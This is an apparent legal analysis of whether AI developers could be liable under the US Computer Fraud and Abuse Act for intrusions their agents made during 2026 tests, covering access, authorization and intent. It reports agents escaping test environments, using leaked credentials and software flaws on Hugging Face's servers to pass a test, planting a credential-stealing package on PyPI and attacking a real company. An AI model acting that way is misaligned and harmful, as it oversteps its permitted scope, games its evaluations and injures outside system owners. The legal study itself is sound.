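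The rival reading is that nobody accessed Hugging Face in the statute's sense. Techdirt reports a general consensus that the 2026 test intrusions are unlikely to be CFAA violations, in part because "no human ever made the decision to break in". A developer could use the same reason to argue that there was no access at all. The Supreme Court called access an "act", and criminal law normally punishes acts that people choose. On this argument, nobody at OpenAI chose to visit Hugging Face, whereas the Comet user chose to shop on Amazon. MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026) reports that Perplexity made a related point in its reply brief, arguing that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts is not intentional access. A developer could say the same about building a model and starting a test.

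The wording of the Act suggests that a person can access a computer without choosing to. The Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer, and if access already required a choice to enter, the word "intentionally" would add almost nothing. Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes its words redundant. The senators who chose the word in 1986 also wanted to spare people whose access was mistaken or inadvertent, which assumes that access can happen by mistake. If no human decided to break in, that is a serious defence, but it concerns intent rather than whether the defendant accessed the computer.

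The rule of lenity would help a developer less than it helped Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect millions of potential shoppers from prosecution for an everyday activity, and it saw Amazon's theory as remote from hacking. Holding that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers would not expose shoppers to prosecution, and using stolen credentials to run commands on another company's production servers is clearly hacking. A reading under which nobody accessed the servers would also reward carelessness, because the less a company supervised its agents, the more easily it could say that no person had entered.

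Amazon's paper-towel example, in which the shopper names no shop, helps test the two readings. If she still "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant goes there, then a person can access a computer she never chose, and OpenAI could have accessed Hugging Face without choosing it. If she doesn't, then either Perplexity accessed Amazon or nobody did. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide between these because it described a user who directs the Assistant to Amazon. A court dealing with an escaped agent would have to decide, at least by implication.

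In Anthropic's incidents, some of the computers may have belonged to Irregular, which built the test environments. If Anthropic's servers ran the model and Irregular's machines carried out its commands, the arrangement resembled Comet's, in which one company's servers sent instructions and another party's computer contacted the target. Applied mechanically, *Amazon v. Perplexity* would then make Irregular the party that accessed the target. But unlike the Comet user, who had asked for something from Amazon, Irregular had asked for nothing from the companies whose systems the models entered. Anthropic ran the models and gave them their instructions, so it is the more natural candidate for the party that accessed those systems. When an outside organisation runs the model for its own purposes, as the UK AI Security Institute did, that organisation has a much stronger claim to be the user.

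The machine test works worst for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI. The fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran the package themselves. Yet in ordinary usage, a person who plants a program that collects credentials from the computers running it has got into those computers, whichever side opened the connection.

### Acting through an innocent instrument

An older criminal law doctrine covers people who commit crimes through someone who is not guilty of anything, known as an innocent instrument or innocent agent. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse put the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder as if she had given the poison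 herself, although the baby had not died in the way she planned.

American federal law reaches the same result. In *United States v. Giles* (1937), a bank teller hid a shortage by withholding deposit slips, which led an unsuspecting bookkeeper to enter false figures in the ledger. The statute punished anyone who "makes" a false entry, and the teller argued that he had made none. The Supreme Court held that "makes" covered deliberate conduct that necessarily led an innocent intermediary to make a false entry. A prosecutor could similarly argue that "accesses" covers deliberate conduct that necessarily leads an AI agent to enter a computer. On the published facts, OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct falls short of this, since neither company's test was certain to result in a model accessing someone else's computer.

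Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person can be punished if they "willfully" cause "an act to be done" that would be an offence if they or another person had performed it directly. This rule applies to every federal crime, including those in the CFAA. Section 2(a) covers aiding and abetting, which requires somebody else to have committed the crime. A model cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors cannot use § 2(a) when the model is the only other participant. Section 2(b) does not require anyone else to be guilty, and it does not say that whoever performs the act must be human, although the cases have mostly involved people.

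Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a rival's price list from the rival's internal server, and the agent breaks in and copies it. The manager never touched the server, and after *Amazon v. Perplexity* a defence lawyer might argue, based on the agent's design, that she did not "access" it. That argument would not protect her under section 2(b), because she deliberately caused the agent to copy the list, which would have been a crime if she had done it herself.

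The word "willfully" makes § 2(b) hard to apply to the 2026 tests. In *United States v. Gabriel* (1997), a federal appeals court read the section to require that the defendant intentionally cause the act and have whatever mental state the underlying crime demands. A prosecutor can therefore use § 2(b) to attribute an agent's act to a person, but must still prove that person's intent. If an OpenAI engineer had personally and intentionally done what the agents did to Hugging Face, it would have been a crime. To use § 2(b), however, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intentionally caused the intrusion, which the company denies. In *R v Michael*, by contrast, the mother intended the poison to reach the baby, although she did not foresee that a five-year-old would give it.

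A developer might argue that the doctrine does not apply because its model was not innocent. If the nurse had discovered the poison and given it anyway, her deliberate decision would normally have counted as the cause of death. Many of OpenAI's agents had recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real. But a human's decision breaks the chain of responsibility because the law can hold that person responsible instead. The law cannot hold a model responsible, so a court would have little reason to treat the model's reasoning as an independent cause.

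Section 2(b) is less useful to a private claimant. The CFAA allows suits against "the violator" of section 1030, and § 2(b) is a separate criminal provision. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a securities fraud case, the Supreme Court refused to assume that a right to sue someone who breaks a law extends to those who aid the breach. A defendant would argue by analogy that § 2(b) creates no civil claim. If Hugging Face sued, it would do better to argue that OpenAI itself accessed its servers.

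### Tool, employee or agent

The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool, but the law has other ways to attribute one actor's conduct to another. Each would lead to a different result when a model goes beyond its instructions.

| The model treated as | Whose act is the entry? | If it goes beyond its instructions | Whose intent counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | That of whoever uses it | Still the user's act | Only that of people |
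| An employee | The employer's, within the scope of the job | Still the employer's, if meant at least partly to serve the employer | The model's could count as the company's |
| An agent in the law of agency | The principal's, within the agent's authority | Usually not the principal's, unless it appeared to permit the act or later approved it | The model's could count as the principal's, within limits |

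Existing law favours the first row. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It says this holds even when a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. Courts had reached similar results earlier. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated after the driver's accident, and did not let the company blame the machine. That was a contract case, and neither the Restatement nor the decision was written with a program that plans its own attack in mind. Still, to show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, a claimant would need the principle that users answer for a program's unexpected behaviour.

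Treating a model as an employee would widen liability considerably. Under federal criminal law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even against its instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with the loss of Hilton's business, as part of a boycott his superiors had told him not to join. On this approach, Opus 4.7 would have been acting within the scope of its work, because it was doing the job Anthropic gave it but targeted the wrong company, which had a similar name. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they were looking for information that would help them pass a test, and an employee who breaks into an office to improve his own appraisal is hardly acting for his employer's benefit.

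The law of agency fits worst of the three, although the shared word "agent" makes it sound the most promising. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and a model cannot legally agree to anything. Developers might still like the comparison, because a principal can often avoid liability for what an agent did outside its authority. OpenAI, for example, authorised attacks only on practice software.

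The concept of agency fits more naturally when someone lends out a password. Law professor Orin Kerr argues in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) that a borrower shares the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent, like an employee who uses the boss's house key to go in and feed the pets. This test could protect a shopping assistant that a customer has asked to log in, but not an agent using credentials it found in a public dataset, because nobody lent them.

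The Ninth Circuit's word "tool" can help a victim prove access but makes intent harder to prove. It makes the developer the obvious accesser when only the developer is using the model, and it undermines any claim that the model acted as a separate person. But a tool has no intent to attribute to its owner, so a claimant who wins on access by calling the model a tool cannot easily use the model's written reasoning as proof that the company meant to break in.

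## Whether the access was without authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer only when the person lacked authorization or went beyond it. Access alone cannot be a crime, because anyone who opens a web page accesses the computer that hosts it. Congress never defined "authorization", but its ordinary meaning, permission, is easy to apply when a stranger breaks into a private server. Courts have had more difficulty with people who had some permission, used to have it, or were using a site that anyone can visit. An AI agent can end up in any of these positions.

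### The gates test

In the leading case, Van Buren v. United States, a Georgia police sergeant named Nathan Van Buren looked up a licence plate in a police database after a man working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to do it. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

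In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Under the Act, a person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government argued that "so" covered any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain the information, including an employer's rule about purposes. The Court held that it refers only to obtaining information by using a computer that the person may use. Suppose an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. She does not violate the Act by taking a file from Folder Y to help her apply for a job with a competitor, even if her employer's policy forbids it. She does violate the Act if she takes a file from Folder X, even if the personnel office would have given her the same file on paper.

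Barrett described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can (gate up) or cannot (gate down) enter a computer, or a part of it. Under this test, outside hackers act "without authorization", while inside hackers, who pass a closed gate within a computer they may use, "exceed authorized access". Prosecutors can charge both groups with the offence of obtaining information, but can charge only people who act without authorization with the federal-computer offence and the two damage offences that require access.

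Barrett also worried that making it a crime to break a computer-use policy would criminalize ordinary users, such as employees who read the news at work and people who embellish their online dating profiles.

### Technical barriers and terms of service

In one footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technological limits count as gates, or also "limits contained in contracts or policies". The next footnote supports the technological reading, because it connects authorization with authentication, the step at which a system checks a user's credentials.

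In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Orin Kerr says the first footnote puzzled him because the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. He thinks the Court left lower courts to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps", and he would use authentication as the test. EFF also found the footnote odd and repeated Kerr's suggestion that Justice Barrett may have needed it to keep her six-justice majority together.

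The law firm Steptoe's *To Understand the CFAA* takes the opposite view, that a company might violate the Act by sending bots to a site whose terms admit ordinary visitors but forbid bots. The footnote does not rule this out, but it is hard to reconcile this reading with the rest of the opinion. Barrett objected that, on the government's theory, guilt could depend on whether an employer had phrased its policy as a limit on access or on use. Steptoe's reading would bring that problem back, because a site could reword "do not scrape our data" as "bots may not enter" and so make a breach of contract a federal crime.

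At least one appeals court has since moved towards a test based on technical barriers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in 2025 that current employees who break workplace computer policies do not violate the Act "absent evidence of code-based hacking".

### Borrowed passwords and withdrawn permission

In 2016, the Ninth Circuit decided two cases about people whose permission had ended. David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to start a rival, and the firm cancelled his login and those of two colleagues who joined him. Three times, the colleagues borrowed the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked at Korn/Ferry, and searched its confidential database of more than a million executives.

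Judge Margaret McKeown's majority opinion in *United States v. Nosal* (2016) upheld Nosal's conviction. She held that "without authorization" means without permission, and that someone whose permission the owner has revoked cannot get back in by using another person's account. Nosal's former assistant had no authority to lend her password to former employees. Judge Stephen Reinhardt's dissent objected that millions of people share passwords in breach of some policy, usually harmlessly, and that the majority's reasoning could make them criminals. McKeown answered that Nosal's offence required intent to defraud, which protects families who share a login. Her answer is incomplete, because the broader offence of obtaining information uses the same phrase and does not require intent to defraud.

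In the other case, Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. In December 2008 it invited users to promote the site to their Facebook friends by clicking a button reading "Yes, I do!", which led Facebook's systems to send more than 60,000 emails. According to Midpage's summary of *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures*, Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Power got around the blocks and kept copying data.

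Power's users had agreed to all this, but the Ninth Circuit held that after the letter Power also needed Facebook's permission. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can turn him away even though he has his friend's permission to open the box. Trading Secrets' *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), a post on a legal blog, says that the comparison lacks nuance. The comparison also makes the rule look more reasonable than it is, because the rule lets a website turn away a visitor for any reason, including that the visitor is a competitor, and not only for being dangerous.

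The court said, however, that breaking a site's terms of use "without more" does not violate the Act. It also said that evading an IP block would not be enough by itself, since a blocked user may never learn that the owner has withdrawn permission.

### Public websites

hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold its analysis to businesses. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as Facebook had done to Power, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against LinkedIn. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court divided computers into three kinds: those open to the public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. "Without authorization" describes only the last kind. Viewing a public page requires no permission, so an owner who tells a visitor to stay away imposes a ban but does not withdraw an authorization.

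LinkedIn argued that the offence of obtaining information must cover public websites, because Congress had limited the federal-computer offence to "nonpublic" computers but had not put that word in the information offence. The court was not persuaded, because Congress had added "nonpublic" to make clear that someone with permission to use an agency's public website could still be guilty of breaking into its other machines.

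The decision came at a preliminary stage, so the court held only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether the Act applied. The court also left LinkedIn free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract.

### Five kinds of access by an AI agent

These cases give a range of answers for what an agent might do to someone else's computer.

| What the agent does | Without authorization? | How firm the law is |
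|---|---|---|
| Reads a public page against the site's terms | Probably not | Fairly firm in the Ninth Circuit; the Supreme Court left the role of contracts open |
| Continues after a block or a cease-and-desist letter | Yes for password-protected areas, if there was a letter; probably not for public pages | Firm in the Ninth Circuit for a letter; weak for a block alone |
| Uses a password left exposed online | Probably | The principle is clear, but the cases concern other facts |
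| Uses stolen credentials | Yes | Firm |
| Exploits a software flaw | Yes, if the flaw gets it past a barrier | Firm for break-ins; unsettled if nothing protected the data |

**Public pages.** An agent that reads a public page does what any visitor's browser does. Under *hiQ*, a ban on bots in the site's terms does not make that access unauthorized. *hiQ* binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, so a site owner suing elsewhere could still try Steptoe's argument.

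Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* when she granted an injunction against Perplexity, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she found "strong evidence" of a violation. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on the question of access, so it did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization. Ropes & Gray points out that the appeal judges treated *Power Ventures* as a case mainly about authorization. They did not overrule it, so a company that itself accesses a password-protected site still has to take a cease-and-desist letter seriously.

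**Exposed passwords.** A developer could argue that a working password authorizes whoever types it in. *Nosal* is a good answer, since the court found the access unauthorized even though the password Nosal's colleagues borrowed worked. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.21 Without Authorization—Defined* (2025), permission has to come from the computer's owner or whoever controls the right of access. Someone who accidentally publishes her password has not given anybody permission to use it. The answer would be different if the owner had published the password for visitors, as with a guest login printed on the sign-in page. An agent might mistake an accidental leak for a guest login, but that mistake bears on the company's mental state, not on whether the owner gave permission.

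Logging in with stolen credentials is the clearest case of access without authorization. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats a thief who uses a stolen password as the standard example. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers had broken into Uber's servers, and Uber later had them sign non-disclosure agreements and treated the hack as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a security flaw. Uber's former security chief, whom a jury had convicted of concealing the crime, argued that these agreements had authorised the access retroactively. The court disagreed because what counts is whether the hackers had permission when they accessed the servers. Judge McKeown wrote that using stolen credentials on private servers was "a typical CFAA violation", as quoted by Courthouse News.

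**Software flaws.** Robert Morris, the student whose program spread across the early internet in 1988, argued that he had permission to use some of the computers on the network. The court answered that he had found holes in their mail and directory programs that let him into other machines, rather than using those programs for their intended function. Courts still reject the argument that a security flaw amounts to permission. Nixon Peabody's *Hacker's CFAA without authorization defense rejected* (2022) describes how a judge refused to dismiss charges against Paige Thompson, an accused hacker who argued that they failed to show access without authorization.

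The law is less certain when the "flaw" is a complete lack of protection. Andrew Auernheimer and a partner found that an AT&T web page revealed a customer's email address to anyone who supplied the serial number of that customer's device. The numbers were predictable, and their script collected about 114,000 addresses. As the legal blogger Corey Varma recounts, prosecutors argued that AT&T had never meant the page to be public, while Auernheimer argued that it was public because anyone could load it. An appeals court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so the court did not settle that argument. Under *hiQ*, Auernheimer's is probably the stronger argument. AI agents often try variations on web addresses, so the dispute is likely to recur.

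### Hugging Face and the lesser incidents

The actions of OpenAI's agents covered most of this range within a few days. Reading the public dataset that contained users' credentials was lawful. Using such credentials was probably unauthorised, because neither Hugging Face nor the account holders had offered them to anyone. There is no serious argument that the agents had permission to exploit software weaknesses to run commands on the production servers. Hugging Face's engineers could testify that no outsider had permission to do these things, and OpenAI's description of the events would support them.

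OpenAI might argue that, as a Hugging Face customer, it had permission to use Hugging Face's computers and at most exceeded that permission. This technical defence would take it outside the two damage offences that require access "without authorization". The defence is weak because a customer's account gives access to the website, not to the machines behind it. *hiQ* notes that a server hosting a public website can also contain closed areas, and that entering those areas without permission violates the Act.

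Under *Sullivan*, a later settlement would not make the July access authorised. Hugging Face could forgive OpenAI and decline to sue, but a prosecutor could still bring charges. Hugging Face has no claim over the agents' escape from the test environment, however, because OpenAI owned the package service they took over.

Anthropic's incidents are mostly straightforward on this element too. Irregular could authorize attacks on its own practice machines, but not on the real company whose name resembled the fictional one. That company's weak security is not consent, provided there was some barrier to get past. Gemini gained entry three times. It guessed a password once, which is as clear a violation as using a stolen one. The other two times it used exposed credentials, and whether that was a violation depends on a less tested rule.

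Other conduct is harder to call unauthorised. The OpenAI agents that read the Securities and Exchange Commission's public pages did not have to bypass any access restrictions. Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of other machines before its break-in. Scanning looks for possible ways into a machine, and it probably doesn't bypass any access restrictions until the model enters.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which lets the public open accounts and upload software. Getting through PyPI's sign-up checks under false pretences looks like a breach of its terms, much like using a pseudonym on Facebook, which *Van Buren* gives as an example of conduct the Act should not criminalise. The claim of unauthorised access is stronger for the fifteen systems that ran the package. Their owners chose to install it but presumably did not agree to let it collect their credentials, and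 a court would probably not treat consent to a disguised program as permission for what the program secretly did. When the model used a security company's credentials to enter a live database, it committed the standard violation described in *Sullivan*.

### Whether a user's permission should cover her agent

For agents acting on a customer's instructions, the main dispute is whose permission counts. The jury instruction refers to whoever "controls the right of access", which could mean either the shopper who holds an account or the shop that runs the website.

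In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), the lawyer Zefang Wu proposes that when an agent follows a user's directions, courts should presume that the company providing it shares the user's authorization. The website's operator could rebut the presumption by showing that the company used the visit for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another product. Wu relies on agency law and *Van Buren*. He argues that a shopper with a valid password is authorized to enter the site, and that an operator who objects to her software is objecting to how she enters rather than whether she may.

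*Power Ventures* is an obstacle to Wu's test. Power also had its users' permission, but it lost, and the court said that it needed Facebook's permission too. Wu's test could produce the same result on those facts, because Power was using people's accounts to promote itself, but the court did not limit its rule to companies serving their own ends. A trial court in the Ninth Circuit therefore could not apply the presumption against a website that had expressly refused entry, unless the provider had not accessed the site.

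Civil-liberties groups made a broader argument in the *Perplexity* appeal. In a brief by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and others warned that Amazon's reading would give companies a "veto power" over how people use public information online. They noted that most Amazon pages are visible without logging in. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, Karr, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) worried about the effect on journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to do at scale what a person could do by hand. Their examples include reporters' scrutiny of Facebook's advertising system, which preceded a federal housing discrimination suit against the company. They argued that if a platform could make such research a crime by objecting to it, it could shut down investigations of itself.

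Site owners reply that they must be able to refuse automated visitors. LinkedIn told the Ninth Circuit that companies would otherwise have to choose between leaving their servers open to attack and putting public pages behind passwords. The court was unconvinced, partly because LinkedIn could still use technical defences against harmful bots. It also feared that letting a few companies decide who may collect public data would create "information monopolies".

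The court's answer works less well for agents that hide what they are, because a site cannot block an agent it cannot recognise. Wu defends Perplexity's disguised browser label as a way of keeping the customer's chosen tool working, and says that sites can protect themselves by enforcing their contracts or suspending accounts. The weakest part of his proposal is that a site can do neither if it cannot tell which visits come from an agent. That is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but not necessarily a reason to treat every unwelcome shopping assistant as a federal criminal matter.

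Wu's presumption would not help the developers in the Hugging Face and Irregular cases, even if courts adopted it in full. An agent can inherit only its user's permission, and nobody who set those tests had permission to enter the outside systems the models broke into.

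## Whether the company had the required mental state

Intent is the biggest obstacle to holding a developer liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the 2026 intrusions. A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat the intent or knowledge of a person, usually an employee, as the company's, which lawyers call imputation. The developers say that nobody on their staff intended a model to enter an outsider's computer, and no published evidence contradicts them.

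### The sceptics' case

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, says he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, accepts that an agent may act intentionally but thinks this would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

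Voss (2026), a software developer and not a lawyer, puts the rule bluntly in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*: "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." Voss thinks this can't be right, because if a programmer tells a bot to make as much money as possible and it robs a bank, surely somebody has committed a crime. But Voss finds no existing law that covers OpenAI's conduct.

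Recklessness alone would not be enough, because the CFAA applies it only to the damage and not to the entry itself. Some lawyers talk as if it would be. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). But substantial certainty amounts to knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness.

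### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the opposing case on September 30 at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports about OpenAI's incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

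Little would be missing from the case if a person had done what the models did. If an OpenAI employee had found other people's Hugging Face credentials, passed them to colleagues and run commands on the production servers, while writing in his notes that none of this was part of his job, a prosecutor would have no difficulty proving access, lack of authorization or intent. Prosecutors rarely get a written record of an intruder's reasoning during the intrusion, but here they have thousands of pages of the models' reasoning.

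But replacing "AI agent" with "employee" assumes the element in dispute, which is a guilty mind. A company is liable for an employee's crime because the law attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company, and no statute or court decision says that a model has one. If we replace "AI agent" with "self-driving car" instead, the same reports read like an accident investigation. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Voss notes that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking, yet prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, as Just Security recounts. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming video.

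One response is that the models themselves supply the intent. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that they were "certainly seeking to access Hugging Face's system on purpose", and that purpose is what matters under the statute. It cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay's *The Phantom Agent*, which argues that courts infer intent from conduct and use it to assign responsibility, and that legal intent has never been a description of someone's actual thoughts. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without making the system a legal person.

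They have a point, since a corporation's intent is already a legal construction. But Congress took the first step in constructing it. In *New York Central* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for its employees' crimes under an Act that expressly treated their conduct as the railway's own. Courts later extended the idea to other statutes, always starting from a human employee's mental state. A judge who extended it to models would be doing so in a criminal statute, without instruction from Congress and contrary to the rule that ambiguities favour the defendant.

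### What Robert Morris intended

Cohen and colleagues argue that two cases support liability for intrusions that no human directed. The better known, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), involved a graduate student whose program spread across the early internet.

Morris wrote a worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing. Several copies on one machine would slow it down, so the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that they had one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site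 between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the instructions arrived too late because the network was clogged.

The statute at that time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the losses as well as the access. He had some support in the congressional record, where members had called the offence "malicious damage". The court held that the word applied only to the access and upheld his conviction. The 1984 version of the statute had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress used "intentionally" only once, before "accesses". The Senate had also said it was worried about convicting people who stumble into someone else's files,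 which concerns access rather than losses.

So Morris lost because his mistake was about the damage the worm would do. He did not claim that it got into other people's computers by accident. He had given it four ways to get in, including guessing passwords, and had released it from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

OpenAI misjudged whether its agents would get out at all. Morris's situation would be much closer to OpenAI's if he had written his worm for an isolated laboratory network and it had escaped through a flaw in the isolation. The court's reasoning would then have favoured him, because it relied on the Senate's wish to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. *Morris* still weakens a developer's argument that its agent chose its own targets or did more harm than anyone expected. It would also apply directly to a user who tells an agent to break into a competitor's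 network but doesn't expect the network to crash.

The other case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. According to Cohen and colleagues, Porsche accessed a car's system through a remote software update that caused unintended damage, and a federal trial court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, and it did not need to ask whether Porsche meant to access the car, because a manufacturer that sends a car an update plainly means to access it.

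### Mistakes about whose computer it was

A prosecutor might instead argue that Anthropic told its models to break into computers, that they did, and that the company's only mistake was about whose computers they were. Claude Opus 4.7 is the best example, because it attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.

This argument depends on how much of the phrase "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" the word "intentionally" governs. If it governs only "accesses", an honest mistake about ownership is no defence. In *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, the law professor Laurent Sacharoff criticises courts and scholars for trying to limit the Act through the words "without authorization" while neglecting its mental element. There are good reasons to think the intent must also cover the lack of permission. The Senate report quoted in *Morris* refers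 to a "clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court read a ban on "knowingly or intentionally" dispensing drugs "except as authorized" to require proof that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised. The Justice Department's charging policy likewise requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson notes.

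Under that reading, Anthropic has a defence if its staff honestly believed that the models could reach only practice machines. The belief need not have been reasonable, although a jury is less likely to accept that someone sincerely held an unreasonable one. The prosecutor also cannot rely on the rule that a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. The shooter's intent transfers to the person he killed because it was already criminal, whereas Anthropic meant its models to enter machines that they had permission to attack.

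Anthropic had also told the models that they were in a simulation. If only people can have the required mental state, what matters is whether Anthropic's staff believed this, not whether the models did. Attributing the models' beliefs to the company would produce odd results. Anthropic would have the necessary intent in the case of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but not in the case of Claude Mythos 5, which persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Yet the staff had made the same error in both tests. Developers would also have a reason to train models to believe that nothing they see is real.

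Judging intent by people's beliefs works better in the reverse case. If a company tells a model that it is in a simulation but knows that the target is a real hospital, the company has the intent that the Act requires, even if the model's reasoning is innocent. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so it could not claim to have thought the connection was closed. But a person can intend to connect a model to the internet without intending it to attack anyone there.

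The same distinction would matter if somebody at Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, knew that the environments were connected to the internet. A claimant would first have to show that the law attributes this person's knowledge to Anthropic, for instance because Irregular was acting as Anthropic's agent. Even then, the claimant would have proved only that Anthropic knew about the connection.

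### Wilful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids confirming what she already suspects cannot plead ignorance. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer that it had bought in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its design was a copy. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

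Alston & Bird suggest that the doctrine could apply to an organisation that deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results. This is plausible, but two features of the doctrine make it less useful to a prosecutor.

Wilful blindness concerns facts that already exist, such as a patent or the contents of a suitcase. Nobody can confirm in advance whether an agent will break into a server next week, so the doctrine fits people supervising a run better than people deciding whether to start one. It also substitutes for knowledge, whereas the access offences require intent. But if an engineer sees an agent working on an unfamiliar server, wants it to carry on and takes care not to find out who owns the machine, she intends the access, and her wilful blindness could supply the knowledge that it is unauthorised.

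OpenAI's known conduct doesn't meet the test. When its monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity did not need to stop. After the package service crashed on July 4, they looked for the cause and blocked the escape routes they found. Staff made errors of judgement, but they did investigate both times. A message telling staff not to check the network logs, because of what the logs might show, would weaken that conclusion. Congressman Greg Casar has asked OpenAI for logs, but the company has not released them, according to a letter published by his office (2026). The letter also says that OpenAI's answers reveal "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", but that is an allegation of carelessness, which doesn't meet the test.

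### Practical certainty

A developer that runs enough tests may be practically certain that at least one agent will break into a computer system, and criminal law treats practical certainty as knowledge.

Anthropic found its first three incidents among more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one per 47,000 runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). If each run independently carried the same risk *p*, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 2% for 1,000 runs, 95% for another 141,000, and over 99% beyond about 216,000. On these assumptions, a company that knew the rate and kept testing at that scale could be nearly sure of another break-in.

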